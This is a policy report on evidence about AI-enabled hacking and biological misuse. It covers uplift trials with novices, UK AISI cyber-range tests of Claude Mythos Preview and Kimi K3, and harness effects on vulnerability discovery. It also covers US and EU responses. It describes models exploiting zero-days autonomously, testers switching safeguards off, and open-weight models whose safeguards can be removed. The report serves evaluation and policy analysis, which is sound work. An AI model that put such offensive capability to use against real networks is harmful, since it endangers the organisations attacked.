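The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which had advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes a similar imbalance. It reports "strong evidence" that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in their operations. In biology, it reports that models matched or beat experts on many tests of knowledge, but that there was "substantial uncertainty" about how much this raised the actual risk.

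### What each kind of misuse leaves behind

An intrusion leaves traces in several places. The AI company may have a log of the attacker's requests, and the victim may have missing files or a ransom note. If the attacker used a new software flaw, the flaw often receives a number in a public catalogue, so outsiders can confirm that it existed and see when the maintainers fixed it.

Researchers can also attack a simulated network without hurting anyone, and repeat the attack when a new model comes out. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported on 13 recent models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They added 17 scenarios to an earlier set of hacking tests, which now covers 32 simulated environments. They also updated their tests of four other risks, but not their biological and chemical tests.

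In those biological tests, a model finds mistakes in laboratory procedures or answers questions about hazards, so they are quick to rerun too. Their scores are harder to interpret than cyber scores, because a model that correctly explains how to grow a virus has only given advice, while one that breaks into a realistic copy of a network has done much of what an attacker needs. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, but that score does not show whether a beginner could have used the model's help.

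The law also makes realistic biological tests harder. A study of AI assistance with weapons could breach national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, so researchers substitute harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments classify much of the relevant data, and developers withhold some results as too sensitive to publish.

The most realistic public trial so far cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. By comparison, a full attempt at the simulated corporate network that the NCSC described cost about £65, although someone had to build the network first.

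| | Hacking | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Records of real activity | Company reports on intrusions, often with the number of victims | Suspicious questions to chatbots, mostly unpublished |
| Most realistic safe test | An attack on a simulated network | Novices in a laboratory, working with a harmless virus |
| Cost of that test | About £65 per attempt | $1.9 million for one trial |
| Main gap | How many attacks would not have happened without AI | Whether advice from AI leads to a working weapon |

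AI companies hold some of the missing biological evidence, and can examine conversations about viruses as easily as conversations about malware. *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, Herald Business' summary of a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, says OpenAI suspended accounts whose users had asked about making and spreading biological agents. The company did not tell American law enforcement, and no US law required it to.

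In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed several blocked attempts by people who may have wanted to use pathogens as weapons, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. Some of the requests seemed to come from state laboratories. These cases are harder to interpret than a cyber intrusion, because a legitimate scientist may ask similar questions and a malicious person may be unable to act on the answers.

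### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results of the $1.9 million trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Most of them worked at Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, who spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

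The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, paid for part of the work and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The virus was harmless and carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

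Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. AI was less useful for assembling DNA, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

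Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in how many people completed the core sequence, so chance alone could easily have produced the gap. Because only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, chance could also have hidden a large effect of AI.

Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

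The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, and they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Doubled odds would have raised the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12.3%, so the trial would probably have missed the effect even if AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who could do this work.

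The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a modest harm, no effect and a substantial benefit, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers had not planned it beforehand. Still, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, which also suggests that AI helped somewhat.

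The upper end of the interval makes a tenfold gain on such tasks very unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. It does not rule out larger gains for trained biologists, who can spot bad advice and ask better questions. The participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, so the 5.2% does not measure the share of novices who could make a virus on their own.

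Experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing the trial's results.

### Other studies of biological uplift

Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. In another study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave biology novices hard questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. The study had only 57 participants, and some had experience testing language models, so they may have used AI better than most beginners would.

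One explanation for the smaller gain in the laboratory is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained by doing experiments. Another is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed transcripts from the Active Site trial and found that the advice was frequently wrong, but that models from 2026 were more accurate.

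If novices failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, better models would help only a little, but if they failed mainly because the models gave bad advice, the obstacle shrinks with each release. The reanalysis supports the second explanation more strongly than the original results did, although it cannot show that novices with the newer models would succeed. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that tests this.

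In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. Like Rodriguez and his co-authors, they write for the biosecurity organization SecureBio.

The largest recent study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), returned to assessing written plans. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, most of them researchers at Amazon, had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with help from an unreleased model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The study found "material uplift" only for radiological attacks, and a retest no longer found it after Amazon added safeguards.

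The biological result is reassuring, but the study set a high threshold for calling an improvement material. The improvement had to be statistically significant, equal at least a tenth of the scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan with AI and when they used AI to revise an existing one. Gupta and colleagues also point out that the specialists were guessing whether each plan would work, since carrying one out would be unethical.

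### What the evidence on hacking could not show

There was plenty of evidence that attackers used AI for hacking, but little that measured how much difference it made. Bengio and colleagues examined whether AI had contributed to recent trends in the main kinds of cyberattack. The amount of data stolen by ten major ransomware groups had risen by about 93%, for example, but AI's role in the growth of data theft seemed limited and probably secondary to other causes. Better detection can also make attacks appear to increase.

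Threat-intelligence reports also have no control group. The biological evidence was better in this respect because the laboratory trial compared people with and without AI.

Public data on hacking made mistakes easier to catch. Bengio and colleagues credit a single AI system with finding 77% of the planted flaws in DARPA's contest. Outsiders can check the contest's published results and see that 77% was the uncorrected figure for all seven finalists combined. An error in an unpublished biological study would probably go unnoticed.

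### Did visibility decide which risk got attention?

The difference in evidence suggests an explanation for the shift in policy:

1. AI-enabled hacking leaves records that outsiders can examine and tests that they can repeat, while biological misuse leaves few of either.
2. Officials can defend a law or a budget more easily when they have such evidence. Governor Newsom, for instance, wanted more empirical analysis when he vetoed SB 1047.
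3. As models improved, officials could see the change in hacking within months. The biological trial took so long that its results described models that companies had already replaced.
4. Attention therefore moved toward hacking, whether or not it was the greater danger.

Bengio and colleagues support the first step, and METR's account of the trial supports the third. The conclusion is an inference, and some of the evidence since 2023 counts against it. Hacking was already easier to observe in early 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI published what attackers had typed into chatbots, yet biology still led the debate. Being easier to observe therefore cannot by itself explain why cyber offense later rose on the agenda. The recorded misuse had also changed. Attackers had first used AI to translate documents and fix code, but later used agents to do most of the work of an intrusion. Officials noticed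 this quickly in part because hacking is easier to observe, but they would have had little to notice if the models had not improved.

Officials have also acted on biological risk without waiting for an attack. Biden's 2023 order set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data, and the state laws cover expert-level help with a biological weapon but not with a human-supervised hack. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the UK government has committed £100 million to an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will support medical research and try to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

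If visibility did shape priorities, it may have shaped them badly, since the harms people see most often need not be the worst. As a made-up example, suppose AI-enabled intrusions happen 200 times a year and cost $5 million each, while an AI-assisted biological attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would cost $5 trillion. The intrusions would cost $1 billion a year, while the expected cost of a biological attack would be $5 billion a year.

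| | Intrusions | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events per year | 200 | 0.001 |
| Loss per event | $5 million | $5 trillion |
| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Likely record after ten years | About 2,000 incidents | No attack (99% likely) |

Every incident report in that decade would probably be about hacking, even though the expected loss from biological attacks is five times larger. But if the yearly chance of a biological attack were 1 in 10,000 instead of about 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be only $500 million, and hacking would be the larger risk. Ten years without a biological attack would be about 99% likely at the higher chance and 99.9% likely at the lower one, so it would hardly help anyone tell which is right.

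The example leaves out the worst cyberattacks. An attack that shut down power or hospitals across a country would also be rare and very damaging, and a long list of data thefts gives only a rough idea of how likely such an attack is.

Defenders of an evidence-led approach can answer that a government should not base its decisions on invented probabilities. An agency could justify almost any budget or restriction by imagining a large enough loss. A legislature also has to specify what a company must test for and what counts as a failure, which is difficult when nobody can measure the harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, but they also warn against waiting for conclusive data.

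This is a good argument for demanding evidence, but the evidence can come before any attack. A trial can show whether AI is making dangerous work easier, and people can then revise their estimates of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their estimate is an opinion, but it gives officials a result to watch for.

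METR recommends running such trials about twice a year, and says the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run them well, not a lack of money. Between trials, companies would keep using quick tests for each new model, and they would build safeguards before a trial showed a need for them. The schedule works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model.

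## Claude Mythos Preview and the official reaction, April to July 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. The company said the model had found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to selected firms and software maintainers under a program called Project Glasswing, and had no plans for a general release.

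Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* pointed out that the difficulty of turning a bug into a working attack had always slowed attackers down, so the exploits mattered more than the flaws. If Anthropic was right, one model could now automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws, which Biden's 2023 order had treated as risks.

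### What Anthropic claimed

In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that a few weeks of searching with Mythos had turned up thousands of zero-days, many of them critical. It described three examples that maintainers had already fixed:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it;
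- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing the problem;
- several flaws in the Linux kernel that Mythos combined so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

The Linux case is the most worrying because complete control lets an attacker steal or destroy whatever the machine holds, whereas a crash interrupts a service. Combining several flaws into one attack also takes skill. Anthropic said Mythos had worked "without any human steering" in finding nearly all the flaws the company described.

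For many flaws that had no fix yet, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. A hash does not show that a flaw is real or serious, so in April readers had to trust Anthropic's total of "thousands".

Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is correct, any company that makes its models better at coding may also make them better at hacking, and Anthropic expected models with this ability to spread before long. It still hoped to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs.

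Some outsiders distrusted the warning. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI laboratories need enormous investment and announce the dangers of their models partly for publicity. Their argument is a reason to look for outside evidence, and a fair amount was available by June.

### Exploits and discovery

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, gathered the public evidence and combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a few weeks after the Mythos announcement, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

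An early internal version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Glasswing participants received was much stronger. Epoch AI says some people had thought the two models were equally good partly because of this difference, and partly because some benchmarks were so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws added to the public catalogue was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, so the organizations were also searching much harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

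The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when they tried Mythos. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did better than earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos on par with elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

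Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploiting flaws was large but the advance in finding them was uncertain. Exploiting a flaw also helps with discovery, because it proves that the flaw is real. That saves maintainers from chasing false reports, which may matter more to them than a longer list of suspected bugs.

### Britain's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos before its release to partners and reported the results on April 13 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a planted weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

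AISI also tested Mythos on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Two weeks earlier, the NCSC had reported that no public model could complete its simulated corporate attack.

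AISI published further results over the following weeks. The figure for GPT-5.5 on April 30 comes from Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, and the May figures from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Published | Model | Attempts that completed the range |
|---|---|---|
| April 13 | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
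| April 30 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |

AISI did not explain in May why GPT-5.5's count had changed, but one extra success in ten attempts means very little. Even Mythos's rise from three to six could be luck, since a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good.

The second range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence of improvement. It simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and no model had completed it until the newer Mythos did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version got stuck in the office network, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment. According to Epoch AI, Glasswing participants had been using the newer version since April 7. AISI's first results therefore understated the capabilities those companies already had.

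The ranges are easier to attack than a real network. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network at the start. No defenders were watching, no security software was running, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

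Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who would stop the attack. Only about one attempt in five would reach the end unnoticed, even if the model made no mistakes. But many small organizations have nobody watching their networks at night. AISI also allowed each attempt 100 million tokens (small units of text that a model reads or writes) and expected scores to rise with more.

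### What was doubling, and how fast

In April, British ministers told businesses that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, but did not explain how this was measured. AISI explained the measurement in May.

The doubling is in the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI gives models a set of separate hacking exercises, each with an estimated expert time, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI then fits a curve to the results of the best models over time.

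This method gave a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, the latter still longer than the ministers' figure of four. If the starting point is 16 minutes, a year of progress would bring it to about 45 minutes with an eight-month doubling time and about 94 minutes with a 4.7-month one.

Mythos and GPT-5.5 both did better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a steeper trend, because its exercises had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos solved all six every time, so AISI could not measure how much longer a task would have to be before Mythos began to fail.

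Other parts of the estimate are rough too. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the exercises and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It also limited models to 2.5 million tokens per exercise, a fortieth of the budget on the range. This limit keeps old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do.

However, the fast growth does not depend on any one model. Leaving out any single model from before Mythos gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar 4.2 months from METR's separate results on software tasks. The public evidence for rapid progress is therefore strong, but it concerns what models can do in exercises, and a doubling in task length does not mean twice as many successful attacks.

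### Kimi K3 and the time that restriction buys

Holding back a model delays attackers only until they can get a comparable one. GPT-5.5 completed the same range within weeks, but OpenAI could still monitor its customers and block dangerous requests. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because anyone can download the model's parameters, remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines.

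On July 16, 100 days after the Mythos announcement, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. AISI tested it with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published the results a week later. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot later released the parameters for download, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

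Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. In one test, models had to write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The strongest models achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, on about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any. Kimi K3's overall score of 32% came from partial progress, but it still beat the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what those models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

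AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Kimi K3's results fit this pattern, since it averaged 17 steps and Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, averaged 16.

If the same gap applied to Mythos, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had similarly forecast in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that Chinese models would reach that level by November or sooner. But AISI warned that the gap it had measured could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat a jump as large as the one Mythos had made.

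Restricting access therefore gave defenders little extra time against attacks on weakly defended networks, since an open-weight model could occasionally complete one by July, but it gave them at least three months against advanced exploits. A company that updates its software every week can fix a lot in three months. Hospitals often can't, because they may take more than a year to install a fix. In a survey cited by IAPS, only 15% of organizations that run industrial equipment installed fixes at least monthly.

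IAPS also reports that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The trend is probably real, but the recent averages may rise because they cannot yet include long delays, such as a 2026 flaw first exploited in 2028.

### The model and the software around it

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, defended the restriction on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic restricted access to give the software industry time to prepare.

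Riegler and colleagues agree that restricting models is necessary, but argue that it misses much of what makes an AI system dangerous. A model that attacks a network works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, stores its notes and checks its results. A better harness can make the same model much more capable.

To show this, they wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws and searched it with copies of a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) running on a laptop. With a harness that included hand-written search patterns and test inputs, the system found all nine flaws. Without the patterns and inputs, the model triggered none of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for only two.

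The experiment shows that a single score can credit a model with work done by other software. It is much weaker evidence about Mythos, because the researchers had refined their harness against those same nine flaws, as they acknowledge, and conventional tools did nearly all the work. AgentFlow, a separate project they cite, provides stronger evidence. It used software to search for better harnesses and, with an open-weight model and 192 specialized processors running for a week, found ten unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, two of them critical.

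But the model matters too. When different models attacked the same network on AISI's range with the same maximum budget, results ranged from Opus 4.6, which never finished, to the newer Mythos, which finished six times in ten. Riegler and colleagues do not claim that harnesses matter more than models, and their experiment could not have shown this because they never tested a larger model without the harness.

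Riegler and colleagues concede that their argument also supports restriction in one respect. A developer testing its own model learns only what its own prompts and harness can get the model to do, and an outsider with a better harness may get more. A developer that cannot tell how dangerous its model might be when others use it has good reason to limit access.

Riegler and colleagues are less convincing on who would be held back by restriction. One defense of restriction is that most attackers lack the skill to build a good harness, so they can do little without a frontier model. They reply that policy is aimed at states and organized criminals, who have the skill, and that anyone can copy a published harness. But an assessment by the security firm CrowdStrike, cited in CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, found that moderately resourced groups were likely to gain the most from AI. These groups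 know enough to check a model's work but lack the staff of an elite team. A ready-made model that needs little additional software would help them a great deal.

An analyst at CSIS, a Washington think tank, questioned the attention to Mythos for a different reason. The analyst thought the urgent problem was that AI made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper, and warned against designing policy around speculative worst cases. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, one operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to search hundreds of servers and refine exploits, but still directed every stage. Withholding Mythos would not have prevented the breach, because the attacker used products already on the market.

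### Banks and the price of an attack

Financial authorities responded quickly, since banks share much of their software and many of their suppliers. By mid-April, Reuters was reporting that the European Central Bank planned to question bankers about the risks of Anthropic's model. On May 19, finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, promised to share more information and map the cyber risks AI models posed to finance. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a July bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, covers both responses. The bulletin gives its four authors' views rather than the bank's official position.

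Aldasoro and colleagues thought AI might favor attackers even if both sides adopted it equally fast, because a defender has to protect every system all the time and an attacker needs only one way in. They estimated what a full attack would cost, assuming it used 100 million tokens:

| Model | Estimated cost of one attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.5 | About a fifth as much |
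| Cheaper models, such as Grok or DeepSeek | As little as $50 to $100 |

These estimates are probably too high. Once Glasswing participants had used up their free credits, Anthropic charged them $25 per million tokens that Mythos read and $125 per million that it wrote. At those prices, 100 million tokens cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of reading and writing. But AISI put the cost of a real run of that size on its range at about $85 with Opus 4.6. Mythos costs roughly five times as much to use, so a similar run would cost around $425. The most likely reason for the difference is that a model spends most of a long attack rereading earlier text, which AI companies charge for at a steep discount.

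Another problem with the bottom row is that a low cost per attempt doesn't imply a low cost per success. AISI put the cost of a run with DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19, but that model made less progress on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the frontier. An attacker could pay for thousands of these runs and still fail at the same step each time.

The disagreement over cost hardly matters to a criminal choosing a victim. If Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts, a successful attack would cost about $700 on the lower estimate and at most about $17,000 on the BIS estimate. Both are well below the $75,000 or more usually demanded by the extortionist whom Anthropic exposed in 2025. The main obstacles would be getting access to such a model and finding a network as poorly defended as the test range.

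Aldasoro and colleagues also reported that defenders were responding. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. Across all software, critical flaws added to the public catalogue rose from about 10 a day between 2022 and 2025 to almost 20 a day after April 1, 2026. They cautioned that such counts also depend on how much software exists and how many people are examining it.

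Their policy advice was based on banks' use of the same software. A bank that pays to find a flaw in it also protects its competitors, so each bank has too little reason to pay. Authorities could correct this by organizing joint searches for flaws and making sure that defenders get new models before attackers do.

### The Five Eyes agencies and the European Commission

On June 22, the heads of six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published a joint warning to business leaders. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) said that frontier models would transform both attack and defense, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

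The agencies asked organizations to disconnect systems that did not need to be online, install fixes faster, replace or isolate unsupported software, tighten control over who could log in, and rehearse their response to a breach. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new. They also asked software vendors to make their products secure by design, but did not ask AI developers to withhold or test anything. Their statement does not mention Mythos or any AI company and gives no test results.

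British ministers had given businesses much the same advice in their April letter. An organization can tighten its passwords within the agencies' timetable of months, but replacing old hospital equipment or industrial controls can take years.

The European Commission has stronger powers over the models themselves than Britain's AISI, which depends on developers' consent. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" have had legal duties since August 2025. Riegler and colleagues note that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, requesting access to a model for testing and, if necessary, restricting its availability.

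These powers are harder to use once a model is open-weight, because the Commission cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. They also do little about the harness. Under guidance the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and building a harness uses none.

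## Washington rejects AI licensing and adopts cyber testing, January 2025 to July 2026

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers to report their safety tests, but President Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. For the next fifteen months, his administration tried to speed up American AI development and limit regulation. Its policy shifted after Anthropic announced Mythos. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government test their models' hacking ability before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreigner access to its two most advanced models without a license, and the company withdrew both worldwide.

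### Deregulation and the AI Action Plan

On January 23, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. The duty to report test results for both biological weapons and hacking had ended along with Biden's order.

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the federal team that tests frontier models from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). As in Britain, the testing continued after "safety" was dropped from the name. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In *After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino wrote that CAISI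 lacked the legal authority and resources its mission required. Its agreements also appeared to cover only models that companies meant to release.

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan's stated aim was to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", but it also covered security. On hacking, it proposed a center for critical infrastructure operators to share information about AI-related threats. It also recommended adding AI to the government's existing procedures for responding to security incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes agencies doing this more than a year later. CAISI was to keep testing frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

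The plan called for federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Suppliers would also share information about suspicious buyers. The government would enforce the screening instead of accepting promises, which made this a firmer measure against misuse than any the plan proposed for hacking. The plan put no new duty on AI developers in either field. DNA screening restricts the materials an attacker needs, whichever AI model he uses, so the administration could act on biological risk without regulating AI.

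In December 2025, Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made some federal funding depend on states not having "onerous" ones, McDermott reports.

### The draft that Trump refused to sign

Mythos changed the discussion within weeks. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (May 4, 2026) reported that the White House's cyber office had just met with technology companies and trade groups to discuss the model. The office was considering a plan to require the Pentagon to test AI models deployed by federal, state and local governments.

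The next day, the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier policy of fast innovation "without guardrails". The White House was also opposing Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organizations access to Mythos Preview, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government.

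In late May, Trump declined to sign a draft executive order on pre-release access because of concerns about stifling innovation. He signed a very similar one less than two weeks later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive difference was that the government's early access fell from 90 days to 30.

The difference mattered to developers because GPT-5.5 had followed Mythos within weeks, so a developer that waited 90 days could lose much of its lead. Trump seems to have objected only to the delay, since he accepted the rest of the review.

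### Section 3 of the June 2 order

The testing system is in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave three departments 60 days to do the work: the Treasury; Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA; and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

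Their first task was to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its model performed.

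The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could use it to:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under rules that protect its secrets;
- work with officials to choose those partners, who would get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

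The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a company planned to release a model to selected banks on September 1 and to the public on October 1, officials could have it from August 2, 60 days before the public. The order does not explain how the period would work if a company skipped the release to trusted partners. It also sets no access period for a model that a company keeps for its own use, the same gap Rosen and Covino had found in CAISI's agreements.

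Biden's order had set its provisional reporting threshold in computing operations, which a company can count. Trump's order instead bases coverage on how well a model can hack, regardless of the model's size, but developers cannot look up the threshold. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, also expects foreign developers to have doubts about giving their models to an American intelligence agency.

Keeping the benchmark secret has some technical justification. Developers cannot train a model on a test they have never seen, and publishing the benchmark might reveal to adversaries which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centers already doing classified work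 for the Pentagon check the assessments. This would keep the benchmark secret but take some extra time and money.

Critics also disputed how voluntary the system was. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote that being labeled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right that the order doesn't require a developer's consent to the label, but a developer can refuse to hand over the model, and section 3 attaches no penalty to refusing.

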